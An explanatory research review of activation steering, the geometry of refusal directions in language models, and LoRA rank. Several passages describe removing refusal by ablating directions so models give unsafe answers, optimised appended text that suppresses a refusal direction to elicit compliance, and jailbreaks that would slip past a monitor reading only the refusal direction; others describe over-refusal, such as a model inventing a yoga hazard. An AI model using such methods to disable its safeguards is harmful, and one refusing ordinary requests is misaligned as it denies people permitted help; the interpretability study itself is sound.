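Fitting Wurgaft and colleagues' spline requires a labelled average for every value, the order of the values and a decision on whether the ends join. That information is easy to supply for days of the week but not for most behaviours. In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) tried to do without it by deriving the path from the model's outputs.

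They trained an encoder, a small network that maps each activation to a shorter vector, so that the distance between two of these vectors matches how different the model's answers are. If $J$ is the matrix of the encoder's derivatives at an activation, the length of a small step $v$ is

$$\sqrt{v^\top (J^\top J + \epsilon I)\, v}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. A step that changes the answer a lot counts as long, and one that barely changes it counts as short. Steering then follows the shortest path between two activations by this measure. This is a Riemannian metric, which is a rule for measuring length that can vary from place to place. If $I$ replaces the whole matrix in brackets, the shortest path is a straight line, so linear steering is a special case.

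| Method | What the researcher supplies |
|---|---|
| Additive steering | Two contrasting sets of examples |
| Curveball steering | Two contrasting sets, a kernel and an approximate way back to activations |
| Spline steering | A labelled average for every value, their order, and whether the ends join |
| Riemannian steering | A list of answer tokens and an encoder trained on the model's outputs |

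Oozeer and colleagues tested the method on the four tasks from *Manifold Steering*. At the end of the path, the model gave the intended answer 1.4 to 5.7 times as much probability as it did with the better of the two older methods. By the earlier measure of distance from ordinary outputs, the paths were 12 times better than the baseline for weekdays and 2.4 times better for months, but worse for letters and ages, which have many more possible answers. The gains depended on using all 4,096 dimensions of the activation. Twenty-two variants restricted to the reduced 64-dimensional space didn't reproduce them.

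The method is label-free in that nobody has to label individual prompts, but someone still has to list the answers that matter, such as the seven days of the week. For a behaviour like flattery, there is no obvious list. *FishBack* (2026) calculates the geometry directly from the model instead of fitting it to data. It also points out that a path along a fitted surface is not guaranteed to be the best one.

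### Inputs that move the wrong way

Braun's thesis measured how often ordinary additive steering fails in Llama 2-7B-Chat, using 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about behaviours and attitudes, with 250 questions to compute each steering vector and 500 to test it. Steering made the intended answer more likely on average for most datasets, but less likely for about a third of the individual questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

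Two measurements of the training activations predicted which datasets would steer poorly. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector and the differences for individual pairs. Suppose two pairs have differences of $(1, 2)$ and $(1, -2)$. Their average is $(1, 0)$ because the second components cancel, and each difference has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with it. Each difference is also 2.24 times as long as the average. This ratio was about 2 in Braun's most steerable datasets and above 4 in the least steerable. If all the differences in a dataset are equally long, these ratios correspond to average cosines of about 0.5 and below 0.25. Even where steering works well, the vector only roughly summarizes the individual differences.

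The other measurement is the separation between the positive and negative activations along the steering vector:

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(v_+ + v_-)}}$$

Here $m_+$ and $m_-$ are the two groups' average positions along the vector, and $v_+$ and $v_-$ are their variances. If the averages are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, $d'$ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. If the averages stay the same but both standard deviations are 2, $d'$ is 1, and for normal distributions a random positive example is farther along the vector than a random negative one only 76% of the time. Datasets with a higher $d'$ had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

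Braun tested only one model, but *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that simple measures of separation track steering success across several model families, even after controlling for other likely explanations. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) traces the idea to a 2023 observation that the vector tends to work when the two sets of answers look well separated in a plot of the activations. Researchers can therefore check separation before steering and get a useful warning that a vector may work poorly.

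### Causes other than curvature

Braun attributes the failures to behaviours that a single direction can't approximate. This is plausible, but low agreement and poor separation aren't enough to show that the representation is curved. Both could also occur if the training pairs differed in several irrelevant ways, or if one dataset mixed several behaviours that were each represented along a different straight line.

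Braun compared seven prompt formats, some with explicit instructions or worked examples, to check whether better training prompts would help. The resulting vectors pointed in quite different directions, with cosines from 0.07 to 0.86. No format was clearly better than the others, and datasets that were hard to steer with one tended to be hard with all of them. This makes poor wording an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out poor datasets, because all seven formats used the same underlying questions.

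Braun also found that linear classifiers could separate the positive and negative activations almost perfectly, even in a dataset that was hard to steer. This does not show that the dataset had a good steering direction, because Braun measured separation on the same 1,000 activations used to train the classifiers. With 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, a linear classifier can almost always separate any two groups, even random ones.

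Raval and colleagues offer evidence that different inputs need different vectors. They divided the activations for corrigibility into clusters and computed a steering vector for each. Many pointed well away from the overall vector and formed groups of their own. A curved surface could produce this pattern, but so could a dataset with several distinct kinds of question.

A small part of the steering vector may also cause most of the damage. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) measured how sharply a model's behaviour responds to small changes in the vector, using a matrix of second derivatives called the steering Hessian. Tiny changes along a few "sharp" directions had large, erratic effects. Steering along these directions alone reversed the intended behaviour on 53–100% of inputs. Removing them from a steering vector typically shortened it by less than 3%, but reduced the curvature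 along it by a median factor of 4. Curvature here describes how behaviour responds to the vector, not the shape of the activations, so a concept with a straight representation could have the same problem.

The vector's strength is another possible cause. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several studies in which one fixed strength changed some inputs too little and others too much. But in the model Braun measured, the differences between paired activations had similar lengths within each dataset, and those lengths varied no more in the datasets that were hard to steer, so variation in direction seems to have mattered more.

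The clearest evidence that curvature itself causes steering failures comes from the experiments on weekdays and number lists, where researchers knew the order of the values and could check what happened between them. Researchers also have evidence that a single vector often fits behaviours such as power-seeking poorly, but much less evidence about why.

### Where a straight line is enough

A short stretch of a curve is almost straight. The midpoint of a straight path between neighbouring days on the circle is 0.90 from the centre, compared with 0.22 for the path between Tuesday and Friday. A researcher who needs only a small change may therefore gain little from fitting a curve. For a larger change, several short steps, each with its own vector, approximate the curve. A single long step can also work if the starting point is always the same and only the destination matters.

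Linear steering also suits many two-sided concepts. In Braun's six most steerable datasets, the average effect was equivalent to multiplying the odds of the intended answer by 8 to 23, although steering made that answer less likely on 9.5–22.5% of the questions. About 150 pairs were enough for a stable vector in most datasets, whereas Raval and colleagues generated 8,000 to 10,000 conversations for each behaviour. Their method also adds computation for every token the model produces.

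*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) proposes using two scores for each concept to predict whether steering will work. If the model doesn't yet represent the concept at the chosen layer, no steering method can work there. If the model represents the concept but the concept's direction doesn't line up with the model's output, a difference-in-means vector fails, though a nonlinear method might succeed. If the direction does line up, ordinary steering works. Across 24 two-sided concepts, those with better alignment were easier to steer.

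Nobody has yet shown that spline steering helps with the behaviours that matter most for safety. Wurgaft and colleagues list refusal and sycophancy among the concepts they haven't tested, and say that a curve or surface may be the wrong description for them. Their tasks were unusually convenient because the answer to each question was itself a value of the concept. Flattery is spread over many sentences, so it would be hard even to measure whether a model had moved smoothly from less of it to more.

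## Whether refusal is one direction or several

A model either answers a request or declines it, so refusal is a good candidate for linear steering. In the best-known result on refusal, one direction seemed to control it in every model tested.

### One direction in thirteen models

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed candidate directions by subtracting the mean activations on harmless instructions from those on harmful ones, then chose the candidate that affected refusal most and other behaviour least. The models normally refused nearly all the harmful requests, but when this direction was ablated they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests. For example,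 Gemma 7B declined to give three ways yoga benefits physical health, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal. *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang et al., 2025) adds that a direction computed in one language covered by safety training carries over to the others.

Arditi and colleagues made a narrower claim in 2024 than their paper's title might suggest. They called their finding an existence proof and left open what the direction represents, which could be "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal. The yoga answer fits that reading, because the model invented a hazard to justify declining. Ablating the direction also left many refusals in place in the three Llama 2 models. When these models ran with their default safety instructions, ablation produced harmful answers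 to only 4–23% of the requests in one benchmark. The wording of those instructions didn't fully explain the result, so Llama 2 may have a way of refusing that depends less on this direction.

### What an ablation can establish

If ablating a direction stops a model from refusing certain prompts, its refusals on those prompts depended on something along that direction. Many different directions can pass this test in the same model. For example, suppose a model refuses whenever two numbers in its activation sum to more than 1.5, and that harmful requests produce (1, 1) and harmless ones (0, 0). Setting either number to zero lowers the sum for harmful requests to 1, so ablating either of the two corresponding directions stops the refusal.

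| Direction | Sum after ablating it from (1, 1) | Sum after adding twice the direction to (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 2 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.04 | 2.8 |
| (0.71, 0.71), the difference in means | 0 | 2.8 |

All four ablations bring the sum below 1.5, and all four additions raise it above that. All four directions, including two at right angles to each other, are therefore "necessary and sufficient" by the standard of the 2024 experiments.

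A failed ablation can also mislead. If the model instead refuses when *either* number exceeds 0.5, ablating (1, 0) leaves the second number at 1, so the model still refuses. The first number still affects refusal, because raising it alone makes the model refuse.

### Cones of refusal directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for further refusal directions by optimisation instead of by averaging activations. They required that adding more of a direction make refusal steadily more likely, and that ablating it make the model answer harmful requests without changing its behaviour on harmless ones.

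They then searched for whole regions of such directions. A cone contains every direction of the form

$$r = \lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

where the $b$'s are at right angles to one another. In two dimensions this is the quarter-plane between $b_1$ and $b_2$. The weights can't be negative, because subtracting a refusal direction would work against refusal. That makes a cone smaller than the subspace its edges span.

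Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They sampled 256 directions from each cone and checked that these affected refusal. As the number of dimensions grew, the weakest directions got weaker faster in small models than in large ones. In Gemma 2 2B, the benefit of extra dimensions levelled off at four.

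These cones are good evidence that no single direction is *the* refusal direction, but weaker evidence that a model has several refusal mechanisms. The made-up model in the table has a two-dimensional cone, since any mixture of (1, 0) and (0, 1) with non-negative weights passes both tests, yet it decides using only the sum of the two coordinates. Ablating either edge of the cone removes half of that sum, while ablating the middle removes all of it. In a five-dimensional version, ablating an edge would remove only a fifth. One shared readout could also explain why the weakest directions in the real cones have less effect as dimensions are added.

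Some evidence suggests that the directions have different effects. In Gemma 2 2B, trying a few different directions from the cone on each request overcame more refusals than randomly sampling the same number of responses with one direction. With many attempts, randomness mattered more and the advantage faded.

### Independent directions

Wollschläger and colleagues also tested whether perpendicular directions act independently. They found a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction and ablated each in turn. Ablating one direction doesn't change the activation's component along the other at that point in the network, but each ablation weakened the other direction in later layers.

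Ablating one direction can change a model's activations along a perpendicular direction, because later layers compute new values from what they receive. Suppose the activation is (3, 4) and the next layer adds the first number to the second. The second number normally becomes 7, but ablating the first number sets it to 0, so the second stays at 4.

They therefore proposed a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions $r$ and $v$ meet it if, at every layer $l$ considered,

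$$\cos\left(x^{(l)}, r\right) = \cos\left(x^{(l)}_{-v}, r\right) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos\left(x^{(l)}, v\right) = \cos\left(x^{(l)}_{-r}, v\right)$$

where $x^{(l)}_{-v}$ is the activation in a run with $v$ ablated. Ablating either direction must leave the expression of the other unchanged all the way through. Several directions came close to meeting this condition and still affected refusal much more than random vectors did. Each new one had to be independent of all the earlier ones, and their effects declined as the list grew. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating several together had more effect than ablating one, whereas combining difference-in-means directions from different layers brought no such gain.

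The criterion rules out one direction acting through the other, but a later step could still add both together, as in the table's example. So what Wollschläger and colleagues call "independent mechanisms" may be separate inputs to one decision.

### Directions a model may not normally use

An optimiser can find a vector that changes a model's behaviour even if ordinary prompts never produce much variation along it. To check for this, Wollschläger and colleagues searched for text that would reduce the expression of one of their independent directions when appended to a harmful request. With the text they found, the model complied in 36% of cases, about as often as when they ablated the direction.

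So input text can reach this direction, but the researchers had optimised the text both to reach it and to elicit compliance, which makes it a poor guide to ordinary prompts. A more direct test would measure whether the direction separates the requests a model normally refuses from those it answers. Another limitation, which Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge, is that they optimised all their directions towards the same example answers, so those directions could be different ways of producing one outcome.

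### What else lies along the average direction

The side effects of ablating a direction give some indication of what else it encodes. Arditi and colleagues found little change on most tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, but scores fell consistently on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that tempt models to repeat common falsehoods. Wollschläger and colleagues compared the drops in score from ablating the difference-in-means direction with those from ablating the direction they found by optimisation.

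| Model | TruthfulQA score before | Points lost, difference in means | Points lost, optimised direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 55.8 | 8.0 | 4.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 61.1 | 8.3 | 4.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.8 | 4.1 | 1.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 46.5 | 3.6 | 2.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 57.2 | 3.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 63.1 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 70.8 | 7.5 | 2.9 |

The optimised direction reduced the loss by 40% on average while removing refusal about as effectively. Much of the damage therefore came from other content that lies along the average direction. Harmful and harmless prompts differ in more than whether the model refuses them, and an average includes every consistent difference.

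The remaining losses are harder to interpret. TruthfulQA includes questions about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which Arditi and colleagues note are close to what models refuse, so some of the drop may come from the loss of refusal itself.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

The experiments so far treat refusal as a response to harm, but models decline requests for other reasons too. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal, using prompts from four benchmarks. Six concern safety or content policy: general safety, a second set of safety concerns, hate speech, crime, inappropriate topics and unqualified professional advice. Four concern requests that a model can't properly answer because they are incomplete, have no determinable answer, need an ability the model lacks,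 or treat the model as a person. The eleventh comes from XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, which is the refusal of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between pairs of these directions was typically 0.4–0.6. The highest was 0.92, between the directions for hate speech and crime, and the lowest was −0.06, between those for incomplete requests and over-refusal. The directions formed two groups, one for safety and content policy and the other for requests the model can't properly answer.

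Two refusal directions could have a cosine of 0.5 here without sharing any refusal component, although that looks like substantial overlap in a space with thousands of dimensions. For ten of the eleven kinds of refused request, Joad and colleagues took their harmless prompts from the same pool. If the average activations for harmless requests and two kinds of refused request were all equally far apart, they would form an equilateral triangle, and the two directions from the harmless corner would meet at 60 degrees, a cosine of 0.5. The cosines show clearly that the kinds differ, but testing whether they share a mechanism requires interventions.

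Topic doesn't seem to explain the differences. The prompts cover 18 subject areas, and every kind of refusal draws on many of them.

### How stable the directions are

Each direction came from only 32 refused and 32 harmless prompts, so sampling error could have made similar directions look different. Joad and colleagues checked this by drawing repeated samples within a category. The resulting directions had average cosines of 0.96–0.99 with one another, far higher than is typical between categories. Some samples must have overlapped, since one benchmark had only 50 hate-speech prompts and any two samples of 32 would share at least 14. But a much larger pool gave a similar result. Directions from 100 small samples had an average cosine of 0.96, and a minimum of 0.90, with the direction from nearly 20,000 examples. Using up to 128 prompts changed the steering results by at most four percentage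 points.

The direction varied more when the dataset changed. A direction built from XSTest's refused harmful and answered harmless prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.70 with its counterparts from the main training pool. Thirty-two prompts can therefore be enough to estimate the average for one dataset well, but that doesn't mean another dataset would give the same direction.

In Joad and colleagues' tests, the direction for mistaken refusals of harmless requests was almost perpendicular to the one for refusals of harmful requests (cosine about 0.10), and it was less stable. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) found partial alignment between the two, and reports that mistaken refusals need more principal components to account for 80% of their variation.

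### Adding and ablating the eleven directions

Joad and colleagues then added each direction while the models answered 200 prompts. They had balanced the set so that each unmodified model wrongly answered half of the harmful requests and wrongly refused half of the harmless ones. Adding any of the eleven directions made Gemma refuse at least 92% of the harmful requests and at least 93% of the harmless ones. They describe the directions as one shared control knob, with nearly the same trade-off between correct and mistaken refusals whichever one is added.

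Part of this similarity comes from steering so strongly. When a model refuses almost everything, refusal rates can't differ much between directions. At an intermediate strength, Gemma refused 91–99% of harmful requests with every direction, but its refusals of harmless ones ranged from 38% to 82%. Joad and colleagues acknowledge that the directions have nearly identical effects only at high strength. Qwen 7B also had an exception, as the direction for incomplete requests barely changed its refusal rates.

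Ablation separated the kinds more clearly. The table shows the share of requests each model still refused after the researchers ablated one direction derived from safety prompts.

| Kind of request | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats the model as a person | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Incomplete | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| No determinable answer | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.28 |
| Needs an ability the model lacks | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
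| General safety | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| Safety concerns (second set) | 0.15 | 0.43 | 0.17 |
| Hate speech | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Crime | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Inappropriate topics | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 |
| Unqualified advice | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| XSTest | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

Safety refusals mostly disappeared, while roughly 30–50% of the non-safety refusals usually remained. Each figure is based on 47 prompts that Gemma had refused. The Gemma column is the most reliable because the researchers did not require the other two models to have refused those prompts too.

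### Why adding transfers better than ablating

A little geometry explains why two directions can look interchangeable when added but not when ablated. Suppose a model's decision depends on a direction $c$, and that a researcher works with a different direction $d$ whose cosine with $c$ is $k$. Adding $\alpha d$ moves the activation by $\alpha k$ along $c$. If $k$ is 0.5, doubling $\alpha$ makes up for the mismatch. Now suppose the activation has a component of size $a$ along $c$. Ablating $d$ leaves

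$$a - (ak)k = a(1 - k^2)$$

so at $k = 0.5$, 75% of it survives, and there is no strength to turn up. Even at $k = 0.9$, 19% survives.

Ablating the safety direction stopped Gemma from refusing 55–66% of requests of the four non-safety kinds, though by this reasoning it should hardly have affected them. Their directions have cosines of only 0.13–0.31 with the general safety direction, so ablating it would leave 90–98% of each. The component they share with the safety direction apparently affects the decision to refuse more than its size suggests.

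The reverse test gives more mixed evidence for a shared component. In Gemma, none of the eleven directions removed more than about 14% of the refusals in a pool drawn from all the kinds. In the main results, a direction averaged over all eleven kinds is reported to remove 70–87% across the three models, but those figures match directions that the appendix lists under other names. Directions that did average the eleven kinds removed 27–46% on average, and in Qwen 7B the results for five samples built the same way ranged from 17% to 64%. So a direction can be stable by cosine and still give unreliable results when ablated.

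### A shared core and specialised features

Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to explain their results. For each kind of refusal, they ranked an SAE's dictionary entries by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones, then averaged the directions of the top ten. Adding that average raised refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, as adding the original directions had. Random sets of entries had much weaker and less consistent effects.

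To measure overlap, Joad and colleagues compared longer lists of 1,000 entries for each kind of refusal, out of 16,384 in the dictionary. Between 878 and 893 entries appeared on all eleven lists, depending on the layer. They call these the shared core. The rest are specialised entries, such as ones for requests to transcribe audio or help with a crime. On this account, each refusal direction is a different mixture of the same core and some specialised entries. Adding any of these directions activates the core, and the specialised part affects what the refusal sounds like.

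The core is probably smaller than estimated. Ten entries were enough to steer the model, so those far down a list of 1,000 may have little to do with refusal. Most of the lists also used the same pool of harmless prompts for comparison, which may have increased their overlap. A language model wrote the labels, and they are unstable. It labeled one entry "missing-input/external-content requests" on the combined data and "malware and doxxing requests" on crime prompts. SAEs can also divide concepts in misleading ways, as absorption and shattering show, so the overlap is better evidence for a common component than for any particular list of parts.

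The effect on wording is clearest in Gemma. Each direction was added in turn on harmful requests that the model already refused. With the direction for prompts that treat the model as a person, every refusal cited the model's nature or abilities. When asked about stealing from an old lady, for example, the model answered that an AI can't steal money. With the direction for incomplete requests, it called the request unclear in 76% of its refusals. Most of the safety directions produced moral or legal objections. The pattern was weaker in Llama and Qwen, which gave safety reasons with most of the directions.

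Joad and colleagues also rewrote the prompts used to build a direction, keeping their topic but inviting a different kind of refusal. When they rebuilt a direction from safety prompts rewritten as requests beyond the model's abilities, ability-based refusals rose from 6 to 26 out of 50. Three rewrites toward safety-based refusals raised those only from 26 to between 30 and 33, and two more attempts to shift safety-based refusals had no measurable effect. The reason for refusing can therefore vary separately from the topic, but the directions only partly control it.

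### Matched prompts and instructed refusals

Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, compared two kinds of refusal using a better control. They wrote 213 sets of four prompts, with each set on a single topic. Each set contains a request that is unanswerable because it concerns something fictional or unsupported, an unsafe request, and a lightly edited version of each that the model should answer. The two refusal directions are therefore computed against separate averages of harmless prompts.

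At the layer where the two directions agreed most, their cosine was 0.70–0.79 in six models. This is evidence that they share a component, though the prompts within a set also resemble one another more than Joad and colleagues' categories do. A probe trained to recognise unsafe requests identified unanswerable ones with 80–86% accuracy, but a probe trained on unanswerable requests reached only 58–63% on unsafe ones, where chance is 50%. Perhaps the second probe learned to detect invented names, which don't help identify harmful requests.

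Refusals that a model gives on instruction behave differently again. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (Wang, Miehling and colleagues, 2026) defines a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of dimensions needed to control it reliably. Control should improve up to that number and then level off, whether researchers add the directions to cause the behaviour or ablate them to suppress it.

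Wang and colleagues found that one dimension was enough to capture refusals of harmful requests in two small models. Three extraction methods gave distinct directions that worked about equally well, as Wollschläger and colleagues' cones would predict. They then told the models to refuse everything and asked harmless questions, such as how nuclear fission differs from fusion. Even five dimensions failed to capture these refusals. Another method might find five that work, and in one of the models, ablating three or more dimensions made answers less coherent, which lowered the scores. The models may also have simply been following an instruction, in which case this behaviour has little to do with the refusals that safety training produces.

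### Judging a request harmful and refusing it

Researchers usually compute the refusal direction from harmful and harmless prompts, so it could represent either the model's judgement of harm or its decision to refuse. Researchers can separate the two by studying cases where the model refuses a harmless request or answers a harmful one.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared activations at the last token of the user's instruction with those at the end of the prompt, after the formatting tokens. At the end of the instruction, activations for harmful requests that the model answered were closer to those for refused harmful requests than to those for harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, they were closer to those for answered harmless requests. Harmless requests that the model refused showed the reverse pattern. So the activations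 were grouped by harmfulness at the end of the instruction and by whether the model would refuse at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions was only about 0.1.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so Zhao and colleagues couldn't distinguish the two by refusal rates alone. They designed a test in which the directions should have opposite effects. They asked the model whether a user's request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" if not. For a request to bake a cake, the model normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No".

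The first of these results is strong evidence, because it goes against the usual wording of a refusal. The second is weaker, because "No" is both the correct answer and a word that a push towards refusal might produce anyway. A reader who commented on the researchers' summary of the work made the related objection that a model that answers "No" hasn't declined to answer. The researchers agreed that the direction may act in a shallow way by eliciting words that mean refusal. The bomb-making version of the test fits this, because adding the refusal direction there changed a correct "Certainly" to "No", as if the request were harmless.

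The distinction between harmfulness and refusal helps explain jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around refusal. For some of them, the reading for harmfulness stayed high while the reading for refusal fell, so the model apparently still represented the request as harmful but answered anyway. A monitor that read only the refusal direction would miss these cases.

Models may also need several directions to represent harmfulness. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varied more across risk categories than the refusal direction did. *Harmfulness directions in Olmo* found that subcategories of harm in Olmo 3 7B share a structured space but do not converge on one direction. *HARC* (2026) reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions are closely coupled in the middle layers and furthest apart in the late layers, and that the structure is similar across five model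 families.

Reading harmfulness at the instruction's last token may introduce a confound. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) read a harm direction there and found that, in 71 of 75 training runs, the readings mostly reflected which token came last. If harmful and harmless prompts tend to end in different punctuation, for example, a direction can separate them without representing harm. This confound doesn't explain Zhao and colleagues' "Certainly" result, but comparisons of harmfulness directions need to control for how the prompts end.

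### Whether, why and how

Most of these results are consistent with one dimension largely determining whether the model refuses, while others represent the reason and shape the wording. Son and colleagues describe this as "commit-then-specify", in which a shared signal commits the model to refusing and features in later layers specify whether the problem is missing knowledge or a safety rule. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found a similar division in Llama 3 8B, where a dominant direction governed refusal and smaller perpendicular directions represented features such as role-play and hypothetical stories. Some of these smaller directions strengthened or weakened the dominant one.

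Zhao and colleagues add an earlier step, in which the model evaluates the request before the refusal signal forms. The evaluation and the later explanation could both use several dimensions, even if the decision whether to refuse uses only one. This would explain why a difference-in-means direction works so well for safety refusals and why many other directions also work, since anything that feeds into the decision can change it. Nobody has traced all three steps in the same model.

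The non-safety refusals that survive ablation are harder to explain this way. They could come from a single decision dimension that the researchers' safety direction captured only partly, or from a second route to refusal, and current experiments don't distinguish between the two. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports a more serious exception. In the models it studied, no direction or subspace tested could remove refusal without also damaging answers to harmless requests.

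Whether refusal is one direction or several may also depend on the model family. *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (2026) compared the refusal direction with the largest change that alignment training makes specifically to activations on harmful prompts. The average cosine similarity was 0.86 in Gemma 2 9B and 0.77 in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 0.50 in Qwen 2.5 7B. Training data is one possible reason, since *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) found that teaching a model to refuse in only a few ways can make its refusals nearly one-dimensional.

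## How much rank fine-tuning needs

Models learn to refuse mainly through fine-tuning, which changes their weight matrices. LoRA builds the low-rank assumption into this training by replacing a frozen matrix $W$ with

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA$$

If $W$ has $d$ rows and $k$ columns, $B$ is a $d \times r$ matrix and $A$ is $r \times k$, so their product has rank at most $r$. Training changes only $A$ and $B$. The constant $\alpha$ is often 32, and $B$ starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, the numbers of trainable parameters are:

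| | Parameters | Share of full |
|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 8,192 | 0.05% |
| Rank 16 | 131,072 | 0.78% |
| Rank 256 | 2,097,152 | 12.5% |
| Full fine-tuning | 16,777,216 | 100% |

In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trace LoRA to the intrinsic dimension hypothesis, which Aghajanyan and colleagues proposed in 2020. According to this hypothesis, fine-tuning only needs to search a low-dimensional part of the space of possible weights. LoRA's inventors made a related guess about rank in 2021, but dimension and rank are different. Multiplying a fixed full-rank matrix by one trainable number gives a full-rank update with a single dimension, while a rank-1 update to the matrix above has thousands of adjustable numbers.

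### Where low ranks fall behind

Much of the current debate starts from *LoRA Without Regret* (Schulman et al., Thinking Machines Lab, 2025), which compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. It tuned the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for every condition. Separate tuning matters because the best learning rate for LoRA was about ten times the best for full fine-tuning, so a comparison at one shared rate can put either method at a disadvantage.

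In Thinking Machines Lab's supervised experiments, models learned to predict, token by token, example answers from Tulu 3, an instruction-following dataset, and OpenThoughts3, a dataset of worked reasoning. At high ranks, LoRA's loss (its prediction error) fell along nearly the same curve as that of full fine-tuning. Lower-rank runs followed the curve at first, then improved more slowly, and the lower the rank, the sooner they fell behind. The lab's explanation is that a small adapter (the trained pair $A$ and $B$) runs out of capacity to store information from the training data.

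Even a large adapter may not match full fine-tuning exactly. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that full fine-tuning had an equal or lower loss in all 72 matched comparisons. LoRA achieved a median of 98% of full fine-tuning's improvement, but it used 3.1–12.6% of the parameters, far more than a rank-1 adapter has.

### Problems that more rank doesn't fix

LoRA can also do worse than full fine-tuning because of which matrices it adapts, regardless of rank. "LoRA: Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models" recommended adapting only the attention matrices, and many later papers did too. Thinking Machines Lab found that this works worse than adapting the multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), even with the same number of parameters. In Llama 3.1 8B, attention-only adapters of rank 256 had 250 million parameters and learned less than MLP-only adapters of rank 128, which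 had 240 million. Adapting both kinds of matrix was no better than adapting the MLPs alone.

Large batches cause another problem. A batch is the set of examples that the model processes before each update. On 10,000 examples from OpenThoughts3, LoRA's disadvantage grew with the batch size, and raising the rank didn't reduce it. Thinking Machines Lab suspects that the cause is training a product of two matrices. In the simplest case, $A$ and $B$ are single numbers $a$ and $b$, and changing them by $\delta_a$ and $\delta_b$ changes their product by

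$$b\,\delta_a + a\,\delta_b + \delta_a\delta_b$$

The effect of a step therefore depends on the current values of $a$ and $b$. At the start $b$ is zero, so changing $a$ alone does nothing. Full fine-tuning changes the weight directly, so it doesn't have this complication.

Later work supports treating batch size as a separate issue from rank. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) found that LoRA's best result at rank 128 got worse at batch sizes of 256 and above, even with a tuned learning rate. *Beware of the Batch Size* (2026) found that the best batch size changes with the amount of data but stays about the same across ranks. Someone who sees LoRA lag at a large batch size could blame the rank and raise it for no benefit.

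### Reinforcement learning at rank 1

The amount of rank needed looks very different in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the model writes several answers to each problem and a program checks them. Suppose a model writes eight answers and two are correct. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25. Each answer's score is its reward minus this average, so the correct answers score +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. Training then makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

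Thinking Machines Lab trained Llama 3.1 8B this way on two sets of math problems, GSM8K (grade-school word problems) and the harder MATH. Rank-1 LoRA reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within noise. On DeepMath, a larger and generally harder set, Qwen3-8B-Base learned at almost the same pace at different ranks and with full fine-tuning. Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*, a guide to reproducing these results, reports that rank 1 also matched full fine-tuning over 500 steps in a 3-billion-parameter model.

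A rank-1 adapter on Llama 3.1 8B makes 224 separate rank-1 updates, one for each of the seven adapted matrices in each of the 32 layers. Each update has its own output direction, and together they can change the model in much more complicated ways than a single steering vector can.

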